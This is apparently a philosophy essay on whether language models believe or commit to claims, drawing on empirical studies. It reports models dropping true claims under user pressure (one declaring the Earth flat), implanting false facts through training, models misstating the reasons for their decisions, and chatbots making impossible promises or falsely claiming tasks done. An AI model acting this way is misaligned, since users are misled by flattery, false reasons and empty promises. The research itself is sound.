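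Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, explained that his earlier paper was a warning about careless language, not a theory of belief. People naturally use "belief" to make sense of creatures that act differently once they find something out, so the need for caution lessens as designers add vision and other capacities. According to *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), the simple systems cannot check their words against the world and update them.

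A 2022 chatbot that answered "1932" could not check its answer. Many current models can search the web, find the bridge's records and change the answer, so this objection is now much weaker. But correcting an answer isn't enough for commitment. A departures board changes when a train is late, and nobody thinks it was committed to the earlier time.

### Whether a norm of truth can bind a model

The philosopher Camila Hernandez Flowerman argues that some common views of belief rule language models out. In outline, the argument runs:

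1. On these views, a state is a belief only if there is a norm of truth for it.
2. Because of how language models are structured, none of their states can meet this condition.
3. So if one of these views is correct, language models have no beliefs.

Hernandez Flowerman applies the argument to both "mere constitutivist" accounts and normativism. Mere constitutivist accounts allow a norm of belief, but only in a trivial or purely conceptual sense. "Beliefs ought to be true" might be like "bishops ought to move diagonally", which is part of what defines a bishop but doesn't give anyone a reason to play chess. Normativism makes a stronger claim, for example that Ruth really ought not to believe that the bridge opened in 1932 if it opened in 1930. The argument doesn't cover views that recognise no norm of belief, so someone who thinks that belief is only a pattern of dispositions can accept every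 step and still hold that models have beliefs.

People who do accept a norm can question the claim about structure. Hofweber and colleagues argued that training can make truth the standard for a model's states. The same architecture can be trained in many ways, and norms often depend little on structure. In chess, for example, a salt cellar can replace a lost bishop, and the rule that bishops move diagonally then applies to it.

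That reply works better against mere constitutivism than against normativism. When someone slides the salt cellar sideways, the player breaks the rule, not the salt cellar. Similarly, a norm could apply to a model's states even if only the developers had to follow it. But if a belief has to bind the believer, the believer must be able to follow the norm or, on Singh's view, to impose it by an act of will. On that reading, the argument covers every machine that lacks a will, however its developers trained it. The objection then depends on the claim that models can't will anything, which needs its own argument.

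### Sampling and choosing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, offers one. Keshet's conclusion is that language models can't be morally responsible for what they produce, but two of the premises would also rule out commitment:

1. Commitment requires intrinsic intentionality and self-attributed action.
2. Models built on the transformer, the standard design for language models, have neither.
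3. So these models can't commit themselves to anything.

A state has intrinsic intentionality if it means something to whoever is in it, and derived intentionality if its meaning comes only from outside observers. In Keshet's example, a person who thinks there is a dog in the yard is mistaken if there isn't one, whereas a thermometer with a wrong reading is malfunctioning. Self-attributed action means taking what one does as one's own, so that one can later stand by or disown it.

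Keshet argues that a model doesn't choose "1932" just because it could have produced "1930", since a random draw makes the output unpredictable without making it anyone's decision. This is right, but it doesn't show much. Operators can remove the randomness by setting the temperature to zero, and that wouldn't bring the model any closer to choosing. Random noise in Ruth's neurons wouldn't show that her answer wasn't hers, either. The argument depends on the claim that a model can't own its outputs, which has little to do with sampling.

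Keshet extends the claim to models that reason before they answer. Some systems generate several lines of reasoning and keep the most common conclusion. Suppose that 70% of a model's lines of reasoning end at 1932 and the rest at 1930. The majority of five will favour 1932 with a probability of

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84.

The vote makes the answer more stable but doesn't compare the reasons for the two dates, so Keshet's argument is strong here. The argument is less clear when, within a single line of reasoning, a model lists 1930 as a possible date, writes that it comes from a page about another bridge, and drops it. Keshet counts this as statistical selection too, because learned patterns produce each step.

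Cappelen and Dever call reasoning of this kind the "just an X" fallacy. A hundred-dollar bill is woven linen and cotton, but it is also money. A brain is a network of electrical signals, but we don't conclude that its owner never decides anything. A sceptic could add that token prediction fully explains everything a model does. Cappelen and Dever reply that nobody has shown this, just as nobody has shown the equivalent for brains. And if the sceptic doesn't count understanding and answering questions among the things to explain, the argument assumes its conclusion.

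*Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) makes a similar reply using the neuroscientist David Marr's levels of analysis. Marr's levels describe the problem a system solves, the procedure it follows, and the hardware that carries out the procedure, and a full description at one level doesn't make the others redundant. But the paper also distinguishes "shallow" concepts such as belief and desire, which depend little on a system's inner workings, from "deep" concepts, which depend on them more. A critic could accept that belief is shallow but still insist that commitment is deep.

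A signature on a lease binds a tenant whether she writes or types it, but not if she signs in her sleep. How she made the signature matters only if it shows that she didn't know what she was doing. By the same standard, a critic has to show that token prediction prevents a model from understanding or owning what it produces, not merely that the model predicts tokens.

Keshet's description of training is also incomplete. It says that training uses only existing text and that sampling begins afterwards, but this is true only of the first phase. The second phase uses answers that the model has sampled. Rewarding a model for correct answers may not make correctness matter to it, but an account of the first phase can't settle whether it does. Keshet replies to functionalists, who define mental states by their causal roles, that matching a person's inputs and outputs doesn't make a system's states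 meaningful to it. But most functionalists also consider causal roles inside the system, so the reply doesn't address their view.

Keshet limits the conclusion to systems that learn by predicting tokens. The sources of the argument differ in scope. John Searle held that manipulating symbols according to rules is never enough for understanding. If so, no computer could understand just by running a program. The psychologist Stevan Harnad worried that symbols defined only by other symbols have no meaning of their own, a problem that a robot with senses might not have.

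### Knowing that one doesn't know

A critic can also turn Marcus's argument about dogs against language models:

1. Weakly believing something requires believing that one doesn't know it.
2. Believing that requires the concept of knowledge, which only a rational creature has.
3. Language models aren't rational creatures.
4. So they can't weakly believe anything.

The critic added the claim about language models. Marcus thinks that rationality makes a mind a different kind of mind rather than just giving it extra powers, but this doesn't tell us which beings have such a mind. Language models are almost the reverse of Fido, who may be in a state very like doubt but can't say anything about knowledge. A model can explain Gettier's cases and point out that a user who claims to know something is only guessing.

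It is uncertain whether a model applies the concept to itself. It might say "I may not know this" only out of habit, so the key question for the argument is whether a model's statements about what it knows depend on what it does know. If they do, and the model uses them as Ruth uses hers, it is hard to see what else the concept would require.

Marcus's theory also requires a capacity to know, because to believe something in the fundamental sense is to exercise that capacity, successfully or not. Jana exercised it when she examined the wrong gun. Since weak belief includes a belief of the fundamental kind, only a being that can know things can believe weakly. Cappelen and Dever say that ChatGPT knows what the capital of France is, while Shanahan said in 2022 that a bare model knows nothing, so the critic can't assume that language models lack this capacity. The argument applies to any machine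 that lacks the concept of knowledge, but it doesn't rule out such a machine committing itself without any doubts, as the archivist does.

### The chat game

Frankish, who described opinions as commitments to the truth of sentences, thinks that language models have many beliefs but make no such commitments. *What are large language models doing?* (Frankish, 2024) starts from Dennett's version of interpretationism.

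Frankish asked ChatGPT 3.5 where the novelist Balzac married, and it answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It then denied that Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, said his bride was in Berdychiv too, and named the same town as the destination for Sally, an imaginary admirer. Frankish argues that to predict these answers, you would have to attribute to the model the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv. By that standard, the model has millions of beliefs. In another trial, it said Balzac married in Paris.

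Someone playing against a chess computer has to treat it as wanting to win pieces, but has no reason to think that it enjoys the game or wants to pass the time. The simplest assumption is that it wants to play chess. Frankish proposes that a language model similarly wants only to play "the chat game", in which it receives text from an unknown source and replies as a cooperative person would in conversation. Good replies are informative, truthful, relevant and clear, unless the user changes the rules, for instance by asking for a story. On this view, a model that replies "1932" is making a move in a game, and it asserts nothing because it isn't trying to inform anyone.

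Frankish calls people's more serious commitments "superbeliefs". A person with a superbelief believes she has committed herself to using some claim as a premise. For example, she might accept that she should avoid monosodium glutamate and that a brand of crackers contains it, and conclude that she should not eat the crackers. She chooses her premises and goals based on her needs, and her conclusions affect what she eats. Frankish says language models have no needs and do nothing with their conclusions beyond producing more text.

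Frankish admits that if we considered only what people say, we might interpret them as playing the chat game too. We don't, because their words connect with much else that they do. Whether the argument applies to a system therefore depends on the system's design. An AI agent might conclude that a bridge opened in 1932, book a hall for its centenary in 2032, and cancel the booking when an archive gives another date. The agent would have used its conclusion as a premise for action, which a chatbot of 2024 usually couldn't do.

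Frankish could reply that the agent still has nothing at stake. That seems right for current agents, but Ruth can be answerable for a date she doesn't care about. People may have begun to make commitments because they had needs, but they may not need to have something at stake in every commitment. Frankish doesn't think machines are incapable of commitment. The paper recommends building social robots with needs and goals of their own before teaching them to reason in language.

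### Whether a model can assert anything

To assert a proposition is to commit to it publicly. A system that can't assert propositions could still have private commitments, but it would be hard to say what they consisted of.

Many arguments that models can't make assertions concern intentions. Reto Gubelmann argued in 2024 that only an agent with its own intentions can perform a speech act, and that present models aren't such agents. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* goes further, arguing that words have meaning only if they come from something with the right intentions, that language models can't plausibly have them, and that their outputs therefore mean nothing. If so, a model that produces "1932" hasn't even expressed a proposition it could commit to.

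One reply is that a speaker needn't fix the meaning of her own words. Ruth can say that the bridge is a cantilever without knowing what a cantilever is, because engineers settle what the word means. The paper denies that a model could likewise rely on other people's usage, but it accepts that people can get true beliefs, and even knowledge, from a model's outputs. A reader who learns the date this way takes "1932" to mean what it would mean if Ruth had written it. The output may still not be an assertion, but this suggests that readers can understand it largely through convention.

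*Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) compares learning from a chatbot to learning from fiction. A novel can teach you the layout of a city even though its narrator doesn't exist and asserts nothing. Similarly, a chatbot's answer can be useful even when nobody vouches for it. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* objects that comparisons with role play usually presuppose someone who plays the role. An actor who announces on stage that the bridge opened in 1932 isn't asserting it, but she could assert it after the show. The paper also doubts that users can keep up the pretence with products that developers design to seem human.

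Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn argue that something can assert only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are and the people it deals with can sanction it. In their view, a model that has only been pretrained fails the first requirement. Training for correctness may fix that, but it doesn't make the model something that people can sanction. Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne look for middle ground and think that chatbots produce "proto-assertions", a category they base on how children learn to assert. A small child who says there is a cat in the garden is doing more than making a noise, but nobody holds her to it as they would an adult.

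Butlin and Viebahn's requirement about sanctions is the harder one to meet. If Ruth is wrong about the bridge, her friend will trust her less, and she may be more careful next time. People can also trust a model less, and developers can retrain it, but neither makes the model more careful in the conversation where it made the mistake. Someone else may also be to blame. A visitor who gets the wrong date from a chatbot on a tourist office's website can complain to the office, much as she could about a leaflet. In such a case the chatbot may assert something on the office's behalf without committing itself to anything.

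### Who would have to answer

The difficulty about sanctions leads to an argument about persistence. On this argument, whoever makes a commitment must still exist later to answer for it. Nothing that produces a model's answer persists in the required sense, so nothing makes the commitment. To judge this argument, we have to decide what the believer would be.

| Candidate | What it is | Difficulty |
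|---|---|---|
| Model | The architecture and weights, which many conversations share | Doesn't change when one conversation settles on 1932, and gives other dates elsewhere |
| Physical instance | A piece of hardware running the model | May handle part of one conversation, along with parts of many others |
| Virtual instance | The model running in one conversation, on whatever hardware | Ends with the conversation, or earlier if another model takes over |
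| Thread | The series of virtual instances that continue one conversation | May include different models with different internal states |
| Persona | A stable character that the model adopts, such as the helpful assistant | May appear in conversations that give different dates |

Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that we talk to virtual entities tied to conversations, not to abstract models or hardware. A company may process one part of a conversation in New York and the next in Texas. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* explains the idea with an online shopping cart, which remains a single cart and keeps the customer's purchases even though computers all over the world may store and update it.

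Chalmers favours the view that the believer is the thread, which survives a change of model partway through a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, report that Goldstein and Lederman agree with Chalmers that the model is not the believer, because no single set of beliefs and desires predicts its behaviour in all its conversations.

Jonathan Birch denies that anything persists even through one conversation. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Birch thinks that the only links between one step of the computation and the next are the transcript and the similarity of the weights, and that these are too weak to make a lasting mind. They answer that much more passes between steps, because the network stores numbers in every layer as it processes each token, and later tokens use them. In Llama 3 70B, a model far smaller than the leading ones, the prediction made at the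 101st token draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 links to earlier tokens. Each link carries 128 numbers, for a total of about 8.2 million.

Some of this information resembles a mental state. When researchers had Claude write a line to rhyme with "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" became active before the line began and influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to an intention.

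Birch could point out that when a conversation moves to another server, the company usually discards the stored numbers and has the same model recompute them from the transcript. The results are almost identical, so the transcript and the weights do contain everything needed to restore the rest. Beckmann and Butlin think that a reconstruction this reliable can preserve the virtual instance. Reconstruction seems to be enough for answerability, at least, since Ruth's friend can still ask her about the bridge in the morning even though she hasn't kept it in mind all night.

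Changing the model is different, because the new model reads the same transcript but forms its own internal states, and might end the rhyming line with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a new mind has taken over. The thread could still be committed to the old answer, 1932, as a new minister has to deal with letters that her predecessor signed. But she needn't believe what the letters say, and the thread might likewise be committed to 1932 without anything believing it. That would fit Tebben's view, which separates commitment from belief, better than Singh's.

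Beckmann and Butlin also take personas seriously, because there is now evidence that personas have a basis inside the network. Researchers had three open models play 275 roles and compared their average internal activity in each role. In one model, just four directions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles. The main direction in all three ran from roles such as teacher and librarian to roles such as ghost and demon. Other researchers found that a direction separating claims a model represents as true from those it represents as false depends on the persona. A probe may therefore detect what a character takes to be true. In that case, a model playing the schoolboy who gets every date wrong might represent the wrong dates as true, not merely produce them.

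The believer could be a persona that spans all of a model's conversations or one that exists only within a single conversation. A helpful assistant that spans them all will still be available tomorrow, when Ruth's friend could ask it about the bridge. But if it answers "1932" in seven conversations out of ten and "1930" in the other three, it keeps contradicting itself without noticing. An assistant that exists only within one conversation can stick to one date, but it won't be there once the conversation ends.

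Companies could address this by saving the conversation and reloading it on Thursday. The same model would recompute nearly the same internal states, just as it does after a change of server, and the user could ask where 1932 came from. So the objection that nothing lasts long enough to answer the user is mostly about how companies run their models.

Copying is a harder problem. A company could reload the same conversation twice, and when users object to a date the model gave, one copy might withdraw it while the other defends it. Both copies continue the original conversation, so it is unclear whether the model has taken the date back. A better memory wouldn't help, since the company could copy that too. Any software that its operators can copy has the same problem.

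## Whether language models stand by what they say

Companies can copy a conversation, but usually only one version of it is running, and then anyone can check how the model treats an answer it has already given. Nobody can observe a commitment directly, in a person or a program. We can only observe how a speaker behaves afterwards. If Ruth has committed herself to 1932, we would expect four things of her:

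- *She holds out against mere pressure.* If her friend just asks "Are you sure?" or looks annoyed, she keeps the date.
- *She gives way to good evidence.* If the archivist shows her an opening-day programme from 1930, she takes the date back.
- *She acts on it.* Asked how old the bridge was in 1950, she says 18.
- *She treats its denial as a conflict.* If she notices that she has said both that the bridge opened in 1932 and that she doesn't believe it did, she withdraws one of the two.

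A speaker could do all of this without being answerable to anybody, so these behaviours are signs of commitment and don't define it. Holding out and giving way are also opposite responses, so a test of only one can mislead.

### Arguing a model out of arithmetic

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested whether models maintain their answers under pressure. They chose five propositions that few people would give up: that the Earth is round, that the Moon landings happened, that Madrid is the capital of Spain, that evolution is true, and that 2 + 2 = 4. In each conversation, the user asserted something incompatible with one of these propositions, and the model rejected it. The user then tried to change the model's answer without offering any evidence about the proposition itself.

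| Type of challenge | What the user argued |
|---|---|
| Epistemic | The model only repeats training data that it can't check, so it should be equally unsure of everything |
| Relational | The user and the model are partners, and partners trust each other |
| Concession exploitation | The model has admitted that it isn't certain, so it must apply that admission to this claim too |
| Meta-argumentative | Whenever the model has to commit itself to something costly, it finds a graceful way out |

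The tests covered eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, and eight successors in February 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. None of the 16 stood by its claims throughout. The older models typically gave in after three to eight turns, and appeals to friendship and trust were enough to sway all of them. One DeepSeek model, asked to take a risk and stop hiding behind its training data, replied that the Earth is flat. Some of the newer models withstood such appeals but gave in to sceptical arguments. These models admitted that their confidence only reflected their training data, then applied this to the claim in question, and finally dropped the claim.

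This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times and counted a model as giving in if it did so at least once. If a model gives in 20% of the time, and the runs are independent, the chance that it gives in at least once in five runs is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If it gives in 90% of the time, the chance is almost 100%. Both models would probably be counted as giving in. Sokol and colleagues don't report how often each model they tested gave in.

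They also counted suspending judgement as giving in. At the start of the *Meditations*, Descartes suspended judgement about whether two and three make five, because a powerful deceiver might be tricking him, but nobody concludes from this that he had never believed that they do.

A speaker can also admit that she can't answer the sceptic and keep her belief anyway. G. E. Moore did something like this when he said he was more certain that he was looking at a pencil than that the sceptic's premises were true. Sokol and colleagues report that no model did this at the point where it gave in, but that is true of any model that gives in. In one of their prepared prompts, the user complains that the model admits it doesn't know the claim is true but continues to rely on it. So some models may have held Moore's position for a while before the user talked them out of it.

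It is also unclear whether the models had changed their view or were playing along. After announcing that the Earth is flat, GPT-4o lyrically described a flat world in which the sun moves overhead like a lamp. On Frankish's account of the chat game, a user who keeps demanding agreement may have changed the rules. Sokol and colleagues told the models not to answer hypothetically and excluded explicitly hypothetical answers, but a model can pretend without saying so. They also did not try the script on people, so we don't know how many people would hold out for 20 turns.

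### Why holding out need not be a virtue

Sokol and colleagues expect core beliefs to survive challenges partly because people protect theirs, often by rationalising. Clifford's shipowner did this when he talked himself out of his doubts about whether his ship was safe, so it isn't obvious that we should want models to do the same.

*Resist, Update, Reject* (2026) argues that when someone contradicts a model, it should resist bare pressure, update if the source is reliable, and reject the claim if the source is unreliable. A model that has learned never to revise its answers is "fixated" rather than reliable. Models that agree too readily are usually trained to resist pressure, but *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that this training can make them respond worse to evidence. It distinguishes pressure from evidence by using two kinds of follow-up message, one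 that only expresses disagreement and one that supplies a relevant reference note.

A model can appear to resist pressure and still be moved by it. In *BeliefScope* (2026), telling a Gemma model to ignore pressure made its answers move less in the direction the user was pushing but more overall, because some now shifted the opposite way. Ruth wouldn't be standing by 1932 if she switched to 1931 because her friend kept insisting on 1930.

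Models differ in which objections lead them to change an answer and in how they reach the new one, and a single figure for how often they change hides these differences. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replayed about 760,000 short exchanges with eleven leading models and compared each with a copy that left out the user's objection. Some objections asserted the opposite answer, and others only expressed doubt. A model's rank on one kind was almost unrelated to its rank on the other. On questions with a correct answer, one model worked the problem out again and corrected itself, while another dropped correct answers without any written work.

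More capable models seem to resist group pressure better. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) put models into four-way discussions of moral questions. When the other three participants all disagreed with a model, the more capable models adopted the majority's view 41.5% of the time and the less capable ones 91.5%. It is hard to say how often a model should change its view, because three participants who disagree with it may have noticed something it missed, and there is usually no source that can settle a moral question.

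### A model's own answer, shown and hidden

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind and University College London, measured both how a model sticks to its answer and how it gives way to advice. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, they asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, to choose between two latitudes for a city. The model then received advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy, and gave a final answer. In some conditions it could see its first answer, and in others the researchers had replaced that answer with "xx". Researchers couldn't run this experiment on Ruth, because they couldn't make her forget that she said 1932.

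The final answer differed from the first in 13.1% of cases when the first answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. Seeing its first answer also raised the model's confidence in that answer by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the model had learned nothing new about the city. The model wasn't simply copying the answer it saw, because in an easier task, picking the even number out of two, it changed 74.5% of the wrong answers that the researchers put in place of its own.

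The effect disappeared when the researchers told the model that the visible answer came from a different model. The model then changed visible answers 33.2% of the time and hidden ones 31.3%. Keshet argued that language models can't commit themselves because they don't take what they do as their own. But the model in this experiment treated an answer differently depending on whether it was presented as its own. This may show only that training has made models consistent with whatever is attributed to them.

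Kumaran and colleagues compare this to a theory of human perception in which people stop keeping track of the alternatives once they have made a choice, which saves effort and keeps them consistent. This resembles Levi's full belief, in which a person no longer treats the alternatives as serious possibilities. But Ruth's saying 1932 is not further evidence that the bridge opened then. If saying it makes her surer, she is being loyal to her answer, and a commitment to its truth would give her no reason for that loyalty.

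The experiment also showed how far evidence should have moved the model. Suppose it has a credence of 0.8 in its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes's rule, its credence should become

0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63,

so it should keep the answer but with less confidence. When the first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved the model's confidence on average 2.58 times as far as Bayes's rule allows. In this example that would take it from 0.8 down to about 0.37, and the answer would change. Supporting advice had very nearly the right effect. An adviser who is right only half the time provides no information at all in a choice between two options, but when such an adviser disagreed, the model switched more often than not unless its confidence was above about 0.77.

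So the model overrated both its own answer and criticism of it. When it could see its answer and then met disagreement, the two errors largely cancelled out, leaving its final confidence only about 0.09 too high on average. A researcher who tested only that condition would have thought the model fairly sensible. GPT-4o and o1-preview also favoured their own visible answers. All of these models are now old, and the figures may not hold for current ones.

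### Facts from a prompt and facts from training

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not: How Deeply do LLMs Believe Implanted Facts?*, tested acting on a claim and holding out for it, using false claims that they had implanted themselves. One was that bakers should bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They implanted 24 such claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, by different methods. The simplest was a persuasive prompt that presented the claim as true. Another was to train the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that took the claim for granted, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. (A third method, which edits the network's parameters directly, worked badly.)

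To see whether a model acted on a claim, the researchers gave it tasks that depended on the claim indirectly, such as writing the code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Except for the most absurd claims, the prompted and the trained models both used the false information. The researchers also challenged the claims, either by telling the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, or by having a second model argue against the claim for four turns. The prompted models often gave the claim up, while the trained ones mostly kept it and often tried to persuade the second model.

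Cohen's lawyer behaves much like the prompted model. She argues from the premise that her client is innocent while her job requires it, and drops it when a friend asks what she really thinks. The trained model behaves more like someone who believes the premise. An ordinary truth probe did not detect this difference, since it classed most of the false claims as true whether the model had been prompted or trained. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models to take facts in the prompt more seriously. This worked better than prompting alone but didn't fully close the gap, because the models still gave in to repeated push-back.

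It is less clear that the trained model deserves credit for holding out, because its opponent was right. The model kept 450°F despite good evidence against it. But one opponent's arguments may not seem like good evidence to a system trained on 40,000 documents that take the other side. Someone who had grown up reading those documents would probably be just as stubborn. Extra time to think didn't help. In one example, a reasoning model wrote that 350°F is the common advice and still settled on 450°F.

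Claims that contradicted basic science were much more fragile. One model learned an inverse cube law of gravity, under which doubling the distance between two objects divides the force by eight instead of four. It used this law to solve physics problems, but when the researchers asked it to find the mistake in a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false. Schwitzgebel could call this an in-between case of belief. It is harder to call it a commitment, because someone committed to the law would have to defend it or stop using it.

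### Decisions that settle before the reasoning ends

Many philosophers have assumed that a thinker first works out how things probably are and then commits to a view. De Sousa and Levi both described it roughly this way. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined the two steps separately to test whether a model acts on what it believes. They had gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, move around a nine-by-nine grid in which it had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step, the model saw the whole grid and wrote out its reasoning before choosing left, right, up or down.

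The researchers cut the reasoning off at many points and forced an immediate choice, to see which move the model favoured. They defined commitment as the point after which the favourite never changed. Early on, the model gave its final move an average probability of 0.35, not much better than the 0.25 of a blind guess. By the last quarter of the reasoning, the average was 0.92. The favourite typically settled about halfway through, after six changes on average. When the model stated a decision in its reasoning, it usually did so hundreds of tokens after the favourite had settled, so these statements are a poor guide to when the model decided.

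At some of these points they also asked the model about its situation, such as whether it was holding the key or had a wall beside it. Its reports were 82.8% accurate before the choice settled and 83.0% afterwards. The model's favourite changed 682 times, and only 14 of those changes coincided with any of six reports about the current situation becoming right or wrong. So the model wasn't settling on a choice by correcting its picture of the grid.

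This undermines the idea that each change of commitment follows a change in belief about the facts, but it is weaker evidence against the general idea that commitment follows from belief. A chess player can see where every piece stands and still change her mind repeatedly about her next move, because she is working out where each move would lead. Her choice depends on which move she believes is best, and the six reports didn't cover beliefs of that kind. Still, the model's uncertainty in the reports fell slightly as its choice settled, and the reports helped predict when it was about to abandon a good move for a bad one.

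In three cases that are harder to explain, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but chose to move into it. If Ruth said a wall was there and then walked into it, we would doubt that she meant what she said. But the researchers asked for the report and the move in separate runs, so the model had not made the report in the run where it chose to move into the wall.

The study's definition of commitment is also very weak. Any series of choices that ends has a last change, so someone who decides by repeatedly tossing a coin reaches a commitment point when she stops tossing. The settled choices were also easy to change. When Okcu and colleagues added one sentence to the reasoning that declared the second-favourite move to be correct, the model switched to it in every case where the probability of its eventual move was below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was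 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence changed the favourite in only 9.6% of cases. But the added sentence appeared as part of the model's own reasoning, so it was more like a thought slipped into Ruth's head than any pressure her friend could apply.

Smolin and Wilder found a closer fit between belief and action. A single number predicted most of the strongest models' decisions, so the gap may be narrower in models more capable than gpt-oss-20b.

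Acting on a belief is also different from knowing why one acted. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) tested four models, each with more and with less reasoning. The models chose between pairs of options, such as two drugs that differed in efficacy and safety, and named the feature that mattered most. An equation fitted to each model's earlier choices predicted its new ones 80.4% of the time, so the choices followed a pattern. But the models named the feature with the most weight in the equation only 61% of the time. Some of these mismatches may come from errors in the equation, which mispredicted about a fifth of the choices. People also misreport their reasons. But Ruth's friend wants to know where she really got the date, and a model asked that kind of question may give a plausible answer instead of the real one.

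### Asserting something and denying that one believes it

Zheng and colleagues used Moore's paradox to test whether models treat asserting something and denying that you believe it as a conflict. They turned each of 200 propositions into three sentences: a harmless one ("The side gate is closed, but that's okay"), a contradictory one ("The side gate is closed, but it isn't"), and a Moore sentence ("The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that"). Overall, the 12 models accepted the harmless sentences most often, the Moore sentences less often, and the contradictory ones least, and people rank them the same way. Rewording the Moore sentences generally didn't make them more acceptable to the models, so the models weren't just recognising a familiar string of words.

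The models also responded to what the speaker was doing. When Robin read the first half of the sentence off a worksheet instead of asserting it, acceptance of the whole sentence rose by 53 percentage points with reasoning on and 40 with it off. The classroom setting alone can't explain this, because acceptance of the harmless sentences rose by only 6 points there with reasoning on and 15 with it off. Acceptance of "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", which Robin wasn't reading from anything, fell by 4 points with reasoning on and rose by 10 with it off.

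The models seem to have reached these judgements mostly by recalling a rule. In 70% of their written chains of reasoning about the sentence without context, they rejected it by naming Moore's paradox or by stating that a sincere assertion implies belief. Written reasoning doesn't always show how a model reached its answer, but a second test supports the same conclusion. Zheng and colleagues asked each model what Robin would say in a given state of mind, and separately what state of mind she might be in if she had said a given sentence. Suppose that Robin has evidence that a glass skywalk is safe, but her fear makes her believe that it isn't. Most of the models predicted that she would say it isn't safe, and ruled out "It's safe, but I don't believe that". But when asked what state of mind she might be in if she had said the sentence they ruled out, many of them chose this same one. Anyone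 who worked out what a sentence means by imagining herself saying it would have given matching answers.

All of these judgements concern Robin, a fictional character. They show that models can recognise the rule for what assertion requires of a speaker, but not whether models apply it to their own assertions. To test that, researchers would need to have a model answer a real question and then see whether they could lead it to say, without flagging a problem, that it doesn't believe its answer.

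The conversations about the flat Earth come closer to such a test. In them, the user got the model to say things that conflicted with its first answer and then pointed out the conflict. The models resolved it, though usually by giving up the fact and keeping whatever they had conceded to the user. Beth faced the same kind of choice when Ada showed her that her beliefs about the murder implied the butler's guilt. So these conversations suggest that the models treat a conflict as something to resolve, but that they usually don't stand by a correct answer when a user pushes against it.

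### Promises that nothing can carry out

Singh modelled belief partly on promising, and promises are easier to check than beliefs. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied a kind of promise that chatbots often make. For example, a chatbot without a scheduling tool says "I'll remind you tomorrow", but it can't send the reminder because it won't run again until the user writes. Unlike an ordinary broken promise, this one was impossible to keep when it was made, so a checker can detect it from the reply and a list of the chatbot's tools, without waiting to see what happens.

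They define a promise to act after the current turn as empty if nothing in the system's tools or set-up can carry it out in time. The system may lack the ability, as when it promises to send an email but has no email tool, or it may not be running at the right moment. It may also promise that somebody else will act, for example that a colleague will call back, when it has no way to pass on the request.

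In one study, researchers sent 293 requests, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning", to four small open models. When the models had no tools and no information about their limits, 45.9% of their replies failed. Most of these made an empty promise, and the rest claimed the task was already done. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed in 4.4% of its replies and usually explained that it couldn't do what the user wanted. It also judged all the replies, including its own. Human annotators found that it called replies empty too often, but the small models failed at least 31.5% of the time even with the most favorable correction.

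Tang and colleagues then added a few sentences to the prompt telling the models that they run only when the user writes and don't remember past conversations. This cut the small models' failures from 45.9% to 25.0%, so many of the empty promises seem to have come from a lack of this information. In the remaining cases, the models made empty promises even though the prompt included it. When models had a scheduling tool, the added sentences didn't change how often they failed. Stricter instructions, which told models never to promise an action they hadn't scheduled, removed more failures but also made the small models turn down more reminders that they could have set.

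Standing by a factual answer can involve a promise of this kind. If Ruth tells her friend that a bridge opened in 1932 and learns a week later that it opened in 1930, he can reasonably expect her to tell him. A chatbot with no memory or scheduler can correct the date if he asks again in the same conversation, but it can't keep an offer to let him know later if the date turns out to be wrong.

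## Whether language models hesitate

When Ruth said "1932, I believe", she gave her friend a date and warned him that it might be wrong. A language model can produce the same words, but they are a warning only if they are connected to doubt. That doubt could take the form of divided confidence, delaying or declining to answer, or judging that one's grounds may be too weak.

### When a probability amounts to doubt

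Researchers often check a model's confidence by testing its calibration. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains calibration by comparing a model to a weather forecaster. At minimum, her average forecast should match how often it rains. A stricter test checks each forecast value separately, so it should rain on about 30% of the days when she says 30% and about 90% of the days when she says 90%.

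Suppose a model answers 200 questions about bridges, half with a confidence of 0.9 and half with a confidence of 0.6, for an average of 0.75. If it gets 90 of the first hundred right and 60 of the second, its confidence matches its accuracy both overall and at each level. If it gets 75 right in each hundred, the two match only overall, and its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. But a model that gave every answer a confidence of 0.75 and got three quarters of them right would also match at every level it used, so good calibration doesn't guarantee that a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

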